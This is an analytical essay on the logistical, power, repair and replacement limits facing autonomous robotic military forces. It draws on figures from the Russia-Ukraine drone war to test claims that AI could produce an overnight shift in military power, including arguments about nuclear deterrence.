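# Logistics, energy and sustainment limits on autonomous robotic forces

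## Robotic forces and the war that tested them

A robotic force is a military force in which uncrewed machines, steered by people or software, do much of the fighting or carrying. The machines fly, drive or sail, and range from quadcopters that fit in a backpack to explosive speedboats. No army consists mainly of them yet, but Russia and Ukraine have come closest. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both have gone from improvising with hobby drones to building millions of drones a year.

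Some writers on AI and security argue that a state with enough autonomous robots and good enough software could overturn the balance of power almost overnight. Its ability to do so would depend heavily on practical matters such as charging, transport, radio links, repair, crews and replacing what the enemy destroys. Ukraine is the main place where armies have had to solve these problems at scale against a capable opponent, so most of the available numbers come from there.

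### The main kinds of machine

Whether its machines return is the most useful fact for estimating what a robotic force needs. A unit that flies a hundred strikes with one-way drones needs a hundred new drones, while one that makes a hundred supply runs with ground robots needs only replacements for those it lost and the means to repair the rest.

Oleksandra Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, gives ranges and prices for most of the flying types. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the French institute Ifri, lists prices for ground robots by type. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, gives a typical ground robot price for mid-2026.

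| Machine | Size or load | Range | Price | Uses | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | Small quadcopter | 15–25 km on a fibre cable; 40–50 km in some reports | A few hundred dollars | One | Molloy (range); rough public estimate (price) |
| Heavy cargo or bomber drone | Lifts about 15 kg; some types 20–40 kg | Up to 40 km | About $20,000 | Many | Molloy; Kostiuk and colleagues (heavier loads) |
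| Long-range one-way drone | Small aircraft, about 3.5 m long | Hundreds of km; over 3,000 km in Ukrainian tests | About $35,000 | One | Molloy; rough public estimate (size) |
| Ground robot (UGV) | From a motorised cart to a small armoured vehicle | Tens of km | $3,000 to over $100,000; typically $24,000 | Many, until lost | Kostiuk and colleagues; Hoover Institution; rough public estimate (range) |
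| Uncrewed vessel | Speedboat, 5–6 m long | Hundreds of km | About $250,000 | Usually one; newer armed types can return | Rough public estimates |
| Humanoid | About the size of a person | A few hours per charge | Tens of thousands of dollars | Many, in principle | Rough public estimates |

FPV stands for first-person view, and the pilot wears goggles that show what the drone's camera sees. Most FPV drones receive commands by radio. Since 2024 many have instead received them through a glass fibre about as thin as a hair, which unreels as they fly and cannot be jammed. The spool reduces their payload and agility, and the fibre snags on trees. Similar small drones now also intercept other drones, and Molloy puts the price of these interceptors at $1,000 to $5,000.

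Ground robots carry ammunition and food, bring out the wounded, lay mines and sometimes fight. Kostiuk and colleagues describe them as disposable tools that are still adapting to the battlefield. The military word for such equipment is attritable, meaning cheap enough that its owner accepts losing it. Ukraine's association of ground-robot makers, which the Hoover Institution cites, calculates that one armoured infantry vehicle costs as much as 77 robots, or about $1.8 million at the typical price. (The association's members have robots to sell, though the arithmetic is plausible.)

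At sea, Ukraine has combined uncrewed vessels with missiles and aerial drones to disable or destroy about a third of Russia's pre-war Black Sea Fleet, according to estimates that Kostiuk and colleagues collected. They add that a navy still needs conventional ships to dominate the water. On land, the main types of robot they list for Ukraine all run on wheels or tracks, although predictions about robot armies often feature humanoids.

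### Remote control and autonomy

Under remote control, a person steers the machine over a control link, which may be radio, satellite or cable. Autonomy covers the tasks the machine does by itself, and it is a matter of degree. A drone may hold its course, follow a route programmed before launch, fly the last stretch to a target its pilot has picked, or find and choose a target with no person involved. The first three are now common in Ukraine and the last is rare.

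The third step, terminal guidance, has changed results the most. The pilot flies the drone to the area and marks a target on the screen, then software keeps the camera locked on that shape and steers into it. The software covers only the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025), but that is where jamming (transmitting noise or false signals so that a link fails) brings down many radio-controlled drones. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that such guidance raises FPV hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, as reported in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. A unit then needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If these hit rates, which come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, are accurate, even this narrow autonomy greatly reduces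 the supplies a unit needs.

AI guidance spread quickly. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine contracted for in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely had it, according to Breaking Defense's summary of a report by CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar. FPV drones got it on a large scale from 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing strike drones followed in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art.

Long-range drones are less autonomous than they look. A drone on a fixed route may fly a thousand kilometres alone, but a person chose its destination before takeoff. In September 2026 the defence publisher Janes relayed a Russian security source's statement that most Ukrainian drones striking inside Russia fly pre-programmed routes by themselves, while people actively control a share aimed at the most valuable targets.

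Software lags further behind on the ground because shelling and wreckage keep changing the terrain robots must cross. Kostiuk and colleagues found that most ground robots were under manual or semi-autonomous control, and that so-called swarms were usually three to eight drones working together. The Decoder reported in 2026 that no AI system in use in the war handles the entire sequence from finding a target to striking it.

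In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer of AI drones in Ukraine's National Guard said that fully independent killer robots had not arrived and that autonomy was limited to single tasks, such as tracking a target or steering the final approach. The obstacles to further autonomy are only partly technical. One of Molloy's interviewees pointed to legal barriers, and Kostiuk and colleagues to cost and unreliable communications. Those obstacles could shrink fast, but for now a robotic force still includes a great many people.

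### Sustainment

Sustainment is the power, supplies, repair, spare parts, crews and replacements that keep a force working once it is fielded. It has always limited armies, because a supply system consumes part of what it carries. Four horses pulling a one-tonne load of fodder will eat all of it in 25 days if each eats about 10 kg a day and they cannot graze. A wagon that has to come back can therefore travel about twelve days out, with nothing left to deliver at that distance, and adding wagons increases the tonnage without extending the range.

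Engines extended this limit but did not remove it. In September 1944 the Allied armies that had raced across France stalled short of the Rhine, largely because trucks could not haul enough fuel from the Normandy coast. The trucks also burned a good deal of fuel on the way.

Robots need no food or medical evacuation, as the Hoover Institution's analysis points out, but they still need maintenance and ammunition. In the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026), David Kirichenko describes a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun that, by the Ukrainian army's account, held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025 with no soldier beside it. It needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all, and each time presumably meant moving someone or something across ground under constant watch.

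The burden with FPV drones is replacing them. Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy, and the Hoover Institution puts the 2026 rate at 9,000 a day. At the 2026 rate, a stockpile of one million drones would last 111 days.

### The drone war, 2022 to 2026

Ukraine had almost no drone industry when Russia invaded. In the spring of 2022 its troops flew commercial quadcopters to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers, and Ukrainian units added signal boosters. Explosive FPV drones arrived early in 2023, and over that year jammers shrank from multi-ton trucks to devices that one soldier could carry. Jammers don't work against fibre-optic drones, which appeared in March 2024 and became a growing part of the threat. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and 70–80%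 by 2025.

This contest created the kill zone, the strip on both sides of the front where drones find and hit most things that move. It exists because there are enough reconnaissance drones to keep constant watch and strike drones are cheap enough to use against a single soldier. By late 2023 vehicles could hardly approach the front, and Ukrainian units began trying out ground robots for supply runs and evacuation.

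Longer-range drones then widened the zone. *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects Battlefield Air Interdiction*, from the Washington think tank the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), describes Russian drones threatening a Ukrainian supply road that runs 25 to 54 km behind the line. Estimates of the zone's depth now vary from 20–30 km (Kostiuk and colleagues) to 20–50 km (the Hoover Institution). Danger falls gradually with distance, so each writer probably draws the edge at a different level of risk.

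In NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026), a Ukrainian brigade spokesman described soldiers taking four hours to walk one kilometre because they had to hide from each passing drone. In many places Ukraine keeps fewer than ten soldiers per mile of front, mostly as spotters for drone crews further back. This arrangement can break down temporarily in bad weather. In November 2025 a Russian vehicle column attacked Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, under fog that had grounded much of the aerial reconnaissance.

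The front is more than 700 miles (1,100 km) long and has barely moved in four years. In the autumn of 2026 Russia's advance stopped almost completely. Cole (2026), in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*, reported ISW's assessment that Russian forces lost more ground than they took in October. The newsletter writer Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, judged it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas, the eastern region Moscow most wants, had run its course. Meanwhile, Russia has stepped up its campaign against Kyiv and other cities, and Bern (2026), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*, recorded three consecutive daytime strikes.

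Both armies had many drones and copied each other's improvements, sometimes within a week. The deadlock is therefore weak evidence about how a war would go if only one side had a large robotic force, though it is much better evidence about what such a force consumes.

### How far to trust the figures

Estimates of who gained ground in November 2026 conflict. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, reported that ISW put Russia's net gain for the month at just under 20 square kilometres. Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reported that Ukraine regained 88 square kilometres over the same month, and Jomini of the West counted a net Russian loss in each of the six weeks to 30 November. Definitions explain some of the gap, since ISW's gross figure of 197 square kilometres included ground that Russian infiltrators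 could reach before their army had consolidated it.

Casualty counts are even less reliable. Each side plays down its own losses and inflates the enemy's. In late 2022, Moscow acknowledged 5,937 Russian dead, while Ukraine's defence ministry claimed more than 92,000, about fifteen times as many (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Inglorious losses*, 2022).

Figures about machines come from fewer sources, mostly Ukraine's ministry, its units and its manufacturers, all of which have reasons to impress donors and buyers. Molloy's 38 interviewees were all Ukrainian or Australian citizens, and some companies declined to share technical data with Kostiuk and colleagues. Russian figures are scarcer and no more reliable. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 9,418 Ukrainian drones in May 2026, but Molloy puts Ukraine's long-range drone launches in March at 7,000. Either launches rose by more than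 a third in two months or the ministry was also counting smaller drones.

Careful authors also publish figures that are hard to reconcile. Kostiuk and colleagues give an average price of $700,000 per ground robot a few lines above a table in which most types cost less than $100,000. The Hoover Institution reports that 9,000 drones are expended a day, or about 3.3 million a year, alongside production of 10 million. Many drones may break, fail inspection or go into storage before anyone flies them, or the larger number may describe capacity.

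Prices and ranges are probably the most reliable figures, because many buyers and both armies can check them. Loss rates and hit rates are the least reliable, because units that know them have good reason to keep them secret, and those that publish them tend to be the successful ones.

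## What the claim of an overnight shift says, and how to test it

People who expect a sudden shift in military power disagree about what would cause it, which matters because each cause would require a different amount of building.

### A superweapon, a drone fleet or a disarming strike

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the most sweeping version of the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, that state could speed up every kind of military invention at once. They compare its position with that of the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

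Hendrycks and his co-authors separate two levels of advantage. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from going further. Under "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralize those weapons and leave every rival at its mercy, which is roughly what other writers call a decisive strategic advantage. They put next-generation drones on the lower level, beside cyberweapons and devices that burn out electronics. So even on their account, better drones alone would not leave a nuclear power at another state's mercy.

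They also concede that superintelligence might supply the blueprint for, say, a complete missile defence, but the speed of building it may still depend on the industry a country already has. This matters a great deal for robots, and they add that many states rely on Chinese manufacturers for key drone and robot components.

Charles Ferguson (2026), a technology investor with stakes in several AI start-ups, argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that power could shift quickly even without superintelligence. It could move towards China and other innovative countries as they combine AI, drones and robots, unless the United States and Europe change course. He thinks non-nuclear military power will depend on drone factories, AI and its data centres, combat data for training the AI, and the political ability to push changes through. China is strongest on factories and weakest on combat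 data, because it has not fought a war since 1979.

Ferguson's production figures show why he worries. He expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026 (presumably including many civilian ones) and Ukraine to make ten million, while an American programme announced in December 2025 aimed for 300,000 by 2027. He believes the United States could have won its 2026 war with Iran by launching tens of thousands of AI-guided drones a day. At 20,000 a day, those 300,000 drones would last 15 days. He does not say how fast "rapidly" is, but he expects mass production to cause the shift, so it can happen no faster than factories can make the drones.

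The third version concerns nuclear weapons. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that an AI lead could undermine deterrence by the mid-2030s. Deterrence works because a country that suffers a nuclear attack can still strike back. To prevent that, an attacker would have to destroy the missile silos before their crews could launch, find the submarines and mobile launchers, and shoot down any surviving missiles. Pimpale thinks all of this is physically possible but has been too expensive.

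His argument turns on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing strategy. If AI cuts one country's interceptor price to $100,000 while its rival still pays $1 million per missile, that country can afford to build a shield and then strike from behind it. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of the rival's submarines, and underwater drones would follow the submarines. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's longer version of the argument, envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and estimates that a country would need two to five years to get there after gaining a sufficient AI lead.

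The weak point is the price cut, which Pimpale puts at about tenfold. He draws on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28–48% of spending, administration and sales 21–22%, and the direct cost of what they sell 31–51%. If AI did all the research, administration and sales work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require direct costs, which include welding, assembly and bought-in components, to fall by 68–80%. Pimpale replies that component prices also consist largely of engineering and testing costs. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This argument is reasonable for equipment made in small numbers, but much weaker for an FPV drone that sells for a few hundred dollars, because parts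 probably already make up most of its price.

Pimpale's forecast needs no progress in robotics, so it is only partly a claim about robotic forces. It belongs here because nuclear weapons stand between winning a conventional war and a decisive strategic advantage. An army of robots that overran a nuclear-armed country would still have to reckon with retaliation. (A leader who turned such an army on his own citizens, in an AI-enabled coup, would not.)

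### Why people press the claim now

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their AI forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the best human team in the world with no AI. Before the update, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

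They changed their minds mainly because of an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, the claim about superintelligence could become relevant before the 2030s. Pimpale's dates would also move. He assumed that AI would automate most programming and routine office work by some time between 2032 and 2038. If a sufficient lead opened in 2028 instead, his two to five years would end between 2030 and 2033. But their forecast concerns AI research, a large part of which is software. It is much weaker evidence of how soon anyone could manufacture a million robots, so an earlier date for the software mostly makes the physical steps more important.

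### What the sceptics argue, and what the war has done to their premises

Most sceptics accept that drones are deadly and useful. They doubt that drones overturn the balance between armies.

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) makes the most careful case against an overnight shift. It argues that since the 1960s better sensors and guided missiles have made the air so lethal that air warfare has become a contest between hiding and finding. Drones do well when their side wins that contest, which takes jammers, radar, other aircraft, artillery and skilled people. The paper uses this theory to test three popular beliefs: that drones favour the attacker, that they help the weak against the strong, and that they make close combat unnecessary.

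The cases were Libya, Syria and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan's drones became famous for destroying much Armenian armour. Azerbaijan was spending about three times as much on defence as Armenia. Turkey gave it drones, jamming units and experienced crews, while Armenia had put its air defences in exposed positions. The drones became much less effective late in the war, once Armenia fielded better Russian jammers and missiles. In the decisive battle, for the city of Shusha, fog kept the drones from helping. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines, then fought their way into the city at close range.

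The study covers only drones weighing more than 600 kg, which leaves out nearly all the drones that now dominate the Ukrainian front. This matters to the theory because an FPV drone hardly needs to hide if its owner can tolerate losing four out of five, whereas a large drone has to hide because its owner can't tolerate losing many.

Evidence since 2022 supports the three findings to different degrees. Drones in Ukraine have mostly helped whichever side was defending, as Calcara and colleagues would expect. The finding that drones don't help the weaker side looks less certain, because Ukraine has halted a much larger army while relying heavily on drones, though it also had Western weapons and intelligence. Close combat continues but has declined a great deal, and drones cause most of the casualties.

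Mandle (2026), writing from the US Army War College in August, argued in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* that drones have not changed strategic outcomes, still depend on people, and are losing their advantage to countermeasures. Much of his evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and events in the war have since made some of it out of date. He put Ukraine's capacity at 4 million drones a year and reported that FPV drones accounted for only 10–15% of destroyed vehicles. He also thought Russia's larger army could outlast Ukraine's, and relayed predictions of peace talks in 2025 that would leave Moscow with the land it claimed.

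Ferguson gives more recent numbers, largely from Ukrainian commanders. Ukraine made more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025, a third of them on soldiers, and hit 180,000 targets in May 2026 alone. Russia was losing about 35,000 soldiers a month and recruiting about 29,000. Commanders have reasons to inflate these figures, but even if they are too high by a third, Russia can no longer count on outlasting its opponent.

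Low accuracy remains a stronger reason for doubt. Greenwood's *Marine Corps Gazette* essay *What Military Revolution?* cites an estimate that 60–80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets in 2024. Ukraine used at least 200,000 drones a month in 2025, so Ferguson's figure of 800,000 successful strikes implies at most one success for every three drones. The two counts may not cover the same machines, and a bomber drone can strike many times. The typical drone may therefore not have become much more accurate between 2024 and 2025, though Ukraine sent far more of them.

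Thomas Greenwood, a retired Marine colonel, also makes an argument that doesn't depend on accuracy. He thinks a military revolution needs new technology, new ways of fighting and reorganised forces together, and that any advantage fades as rivals copy it or find a counter. He uses the laser-guided bomb as an example of a weapon that matured slowly. The United States used about as many in a 1972 campaign against North Vietnam as in the 1991 Gulf War, and needed the two decades in between to make them far more effective. Ukraine and Russia have confirmed that rivals copy each other, but they have also shown that an army can absorb a new weapon in much less than two decades.

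Salinas and LeVay called drones a military revolution in 2025, but have since changed their minds, in the opposite direction from most commentators. *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026) compares drones with medieval cavalry, which they think dominated because the Roman institutions that trained good infantry had collapsed. They argue that the front froze because Russia failed to win control of the air or coordinate its tanks, infantry and artillery, and that a frozen front is ideal for drones. In their view, an army that moved quickly could overrun the launch sites and drive off the pilots.

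If this is right, the war in Ukraine makes drones look more effective than they would be against a first-rate army. But this is untested, because, as Salinas and LeVay note, two large forces have yet to meet on the move in a battle full of drones. They also admit that they may have judged Russia by a Western standard that no longer fits.

Two essays from West Point's Modern War Institute bear more directly on supply and on nuclear weapons. In one, Sandor Fabian, a former Hungarian special forces officer, describes a drone as the visible part of a system of operators, mechanics, batteries, spare parts, communications and factories. Viewers rarely see that system, or the failures, because units post videos of hits. Evidence from Ukraine has strengthened this argument. Fabian goes too far when he adds that drones do not hold defensive lines, since a Ukrainian ground robot reportedly held a position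 for 45 days.

In the other Modern War Institute essay, Iskander Rehman doubts that even superintelligence would end nuclear deterrence. AI that helps one side find submarines could also help the other side hide its own, for instance with underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature. Leads in this contest may therefore be brief and hard to measure. He also notes that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies. That comparison is weaker for small drones, which went from a hobby product to millions a year in about three years.

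Mandle makes an exception for full autonomy. Swarms that needed no operator would have no control link to jam, and he thinks they would be too fast for any defence that people control by hand. He thus agrees with the believers in an overnight shift that a change in software could produce one.

### A lead in software and a lead in machines

The most believable form of the overnight claim is a software update, which works only for a state that already owns the machines. A gigabit connection can carry a one-terabyte file, larger than many AI models, in a little over two hours. A state with better targeting software could install it within days on every machine that already has a suitable camera and processor. At the hit rates reported for terminal guidance, 100,000 drones would be enough for 50,000 to 100,000 targets, compared with about 11,000 to 12,500 without it.

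The speed of copying also helps the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to protect AI models from theft by a superpower, because this could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. Rivals can also catch up without stealing. Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months, far shorter than the two to five years he allows for turning a lead into satellites and interceptors. His scenario therefore requires the lead to grow, which he argues might happen because AI companies may become more secretive and the country with the stronger AI can use it to improve faster.

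Machines are slower to copy than software and harder to steal in bulk. A country with 500,000 ground robots keeps that advantage until its rival builds a similar number or destroys them, but it first has to build, transport and charge them and find people to repair them. A lead in fielded machines therefore takes longer to gain and to lose than a software lead, which can appear suddenly and disappear almost as fast. An overnight shift would require either a software lead that lasts until the state also has a lead in fielded machines, or a large fleet that is already built when the better software arrives.

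### What "overnight" could mean

The word covers at least three time scales, and a state can change different things on each.

| Time scale | What a state can change | What it mostly cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Software on machines that can run it; targets and routes; how fast it uses its stocks | The number of machines, trained crews, chargers and spare parts |
| Months | Output of existing factories; number of operators and mechanics; simple modifications | The number of large component plants; major new types of machine |
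| A year or more | New factories, new designs, power supply, satellite constellations | Little, unless an opponent interferes |

Over a few days, then, a state fights with what it already has. A surprise attack using that stock could still do great damage, so the size of the stock is the first thing to check when someone predicts a shift within a week.

Russia and Ukraine have surprised each other on a timescale of months. Even in their war, fielding a technology usually takes longer than inventing it. AI guidance, for example, was still rare among the drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 and spread widely only in 2025.

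Pimpale's nuclear scenario has the longest timescale, at two to five years. That is alarmingly fast for an upheaval in nuclear strategy, but a rival would have time to notice at least some of the satellites and interceptors and respond. Robots that build robots might shorten the construction if a country started with enough of them.

### Five questions

To judge a particular claim, a reader can ask the following about the state that would supposedly come out ahead.

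1. Can it build enough machines, with components it can actually obtain?
2. Can it power them and move them to where they are needed?
3. Can it keep them under control when the enemy attacks their links and navigation?
4. Can it repair them, and replace the ones it loses?
5. What will the opponent do meanwhile?

The slowest step determines when the force is ready. Suppose a state needs a week to install new software, four months to build the robots, two months to train the operators and six months to obtain the generators and chargers. If all this work happens at the same time, the force is ready in six months, and halving the time for software or robots doesn't make it ready sooner. If the operators can't start training until the robots arrive, they also finish at six months, and any delay in building the robots then delays the whole force.

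The same reasoning limits how much AI can speed up a single project. If a machine needs twelve months of design followed by twelve months of testing and factory construction, AI that makes the design work ten times faster cuts the total from 24 months to about 13. Infinitely fast design would save only about one month more. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Pimpale accepts it. Once research becomes cheap enough, he writes, projects will wait for people to run the experiments. But AI may also shorten the tests, by simulating some of them and designing the rest better, so a forecaster has to ask which physical steps it cannot shorten.

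The opponent affects the answer differently from the other four because its actions determine how many machines are enough, and it may act before the force exists. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that threatens their survival, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. A less desperate opponent can copy the machines, jam them, bomb the factories or threaten nuclear retaliation.

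Duration matters as well as readiness. A state that can't replace its losses may still win if the war ends before its stock runs out, so a short campaign against a weak neighbour can pass the test even when a long war against an equal fails it.

### An example force

The example force makes 1,000 ground-robot trips a day. Each robot carries 200 kg of cargo on a 30 km round trip, and 5% of trips end with the loss of the robot. Ukraine's ground robots made about 800 trips a day in August 2026, by a rough public estimate, so the example rate is about a quarter higher.

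Together the robots set out with 200 tonnes a day and would cover 30,000 km if all of them came back. At an assumed loss rate of 5%, about 50 robots fail to return each day. Replacing them at the typical 2026 price of $24,000 each costs $1.2 million a day, far less than Ukraine spends on its war. Real loss rates vary with the weather, the route and the enemy.

The example force only carries supplies, a much smaller task than conquering a country. A robotic force meant to overturn the balance of power might have to do 100 times as much work. Many of the totals grow in proportion, so at the same loss rate it would lose 5,000 ground robots a day, or 150,000 a month. Radio channels and roads are harder to scale up, because 100 times as many machines would have to share much the same airwaves and the same few tracks to the front.

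## Counting losses and the replacements they require

The example force loses about 50 robots a day. Whether it can carry on depends on how quickly new ones arrive, and one short equation connects the two:

change in stock per day = deliveries per day − losses per day

Losses per day equal the number of trips per day times the loss rate per trip. A robot with a 5% risk of being lost on every trip makes 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 trips on average, counting the one it doesn't come back from. The number of trips varies widely between robots, with about half lost by the 14th trip and more than a third still running after the 20th.

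The stock holds steady when deliveries match losses, and its size is then:

stock = deliveries per day × average life in days

If each robot makes one trip a day, 20 trips take 20 days, and 50 deliveries a day keep 1,000 robots in service. If each goes out only every second day, it lasts 40 days, and the same 50 deliveries keep up a fleet of 2,000. The bigger fleet makes the same number of trips and loses the same number of robots. Replacement needs therefore come from the amount of work and the danger of doing it, and a commander can't reduce them by owning more machines. (A real fleet would need to be larger than either figure, because some robots are always waiting for repair.)

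The table shows what 1,000 trips a day would require at three loss rates, with robots at the typical price of $24,000.

| Loss rate per trip | Average life | Lost per day | Lost per 30-day month | Lost per year | Cost of a year's replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 trips | 20 | 600 | 7,300 | $175 million |
| 5% | 20 trips | 50 | 1,500 | 18,250 | $438 million |
| 10% | 10 trips | 100 | 3,000 | 36,500 | $876 million |

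Bringing 90% of robots home sounds only slightly worse than bringing home 98%, but it takes five times as many replacements.

A force whose deliveries only just replace its losses will shrink if the loss rate rises and deliveries don't. Suppose losses in the example force double to 10% per trip while 50 new robots a day keep arriving. If each robot still makes one trip a day, the fleet shrinks towards 500, reaching about 520 after a month, and the cargo it carries each day roughly halves. The decline levels off because a smaller fleet makes fewer trips and so loses fewer robots. If commanders instead keep up 1,000 trips a day by sending the survivors out more often, losses stay at 100 a day and the last robot is gone after 20 days.

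Ordering more robots helps only after a delay. In *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, an interview by Liuksikov (2025), a robot company commander in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that a robot usually took four to eight months to get from the manufacturer to a combat unit. If keeping 1,000 robots at work required 50 replacements a day, 6,000 to 12,000 would be in the supply chain at any time. He added that the front's requirements changed every two months, so some robots would be out of date on arrival. He was describing state purchasing in 2025 and hoped that about half of the problem would be fixed in 2026.

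### How long ground robots last

Ukraine's ground robots now make about as many trips as the example force. The country's defence ministry counted just over 7,500 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and more than 31,000 in October, or about 1,000 a day, according to Charter 97's *Украина в четыре раза увеличила число миссий наземных роботов на фронте* (2026). Most missions carried supplies or evacuated the wounded.

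The number of robots lost on those trips is much less clear. In August the Ukrainian news outlet NV (2026) reported a Khartiia Corps robot company commander's estimate that a supply robot survives only three or four missions around Kupiansk, in the Kharkiv region, and perhaps 15 to 20 elsewhere. Those lifetimes correspond to loss rates of 25–33% and 5–7% per trip. At the Kupiansk rate, the example force would lose 7,500 to 10,000 robots a month instead of 1,500. *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that such robots used to manage 12 to 15 missions before FPV drones and mines shortened their lives. Its source was also a Khartiia commander, so the two reports may rest on one unit's experience.

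The national totals suggest that Kupiansk is exceptional. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Robots at work* (2026) reports about 112,000 supply and evacuation missions between January and early September. If robots everywhere had lasted only three or four missions, Ukraine would have lost 28,000 to 37,000 of them. NV reports that Ukraine had contracted for just over 22,000 by late July, many of which had presumably not reached the front. At 15 to 20 missions per robot, Ukraine would have lost 5,600 to 7,500, which is much more plausible.

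Operators in an Azov company told the Odessa Journal that Russian drones destroy more than ten of their robots a month. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026) reports that one battalion in the Azov Corps moves over 40 tonnes a month by robot, or about 200 trips at 200 kg each. If the company does most of that work, it loses a robot on around 5% of trips. This rough check also supports the example's 5% as a fair guess for an ordinary sector in 2026, though it is far too low for the worst sectors.

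Calculating a loss rate per trip requires the number of trips as well as the number of robots destroyed, and nobody has published the number of Russian trips. The number destroyed is also uncertain. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine claimed in *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) that more than 500 Russian robots were destroyed or knocked out in August, about 16 a day. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, compared the claim of over 4,000 hits that year with a separate tally by Ukraine's General Staff, which counted only 3,213 since 2022. That tally was 1,306 on 3 May, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger* (2026), so it rose by about nine a day from then until late November.

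Part of the gap probably exists because some machines are hit but not destroyed. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, describes a similar problem with artillery. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as publicly claimed, because crews recovered and repaired many of the rest.

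In *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'*, Indyukhova (2026) describes watching from a Ukrainian unit near Kupiansk as a drone attacked a supply robot halfway to its destination and set the cargo on fire. The unit's commander thought mechanics could probably repair the robot, so a planner ordering replacements would not count it as a loss, even though the delivery failed. An officer quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five because of Russian drones and rough terrain. This failure rate is much higher than most loss rates, presumably because some of those robots got stuck or turned back.

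### Why the loss rate moves

Loss projections for a year ahead have to allow for the enemy's reaction. A Ukrainian battalion commander quoted in razomua.media's *Russia allocated separate drone units for hunting on MLRS* said that losses rise with the number of robots because the Russians now know what to look for, and that Russia has formed drone units to attack supply lines. Operators make these attacks easier when they repeat routes, and another Ukrainian commander told Euromaidan Press that he had seen operators use the same supply route for half a year.

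The American-made GMLRS guided rocket shows how much such adaptation can lower hit rates. According to Ukrainian military data in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, nearly 70% of these rockets hit their targets in 2022, around 30% in 2023–2024 and often only about 8% in 2025. A planner who had set requirements using the 2022 rate would have needed almost nine times as many rockets to achieve the same number of hits at 8%. The researchers behind these figures think better reconnaissance and jamming could raise the rate again.

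If every kilometre is equally dangerous, doubling the example force's round trip from 30 to 60 km raises its loss rate from 5% to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²), because each robot has to survive the original risk twice. The force therefore needs more robots when the kill zone widens, even if the enemy's drones don't improve.

### Drones that never come back

For one-way drones, the useful number is how many launches each success takes, which is 1 divided by the success rate.

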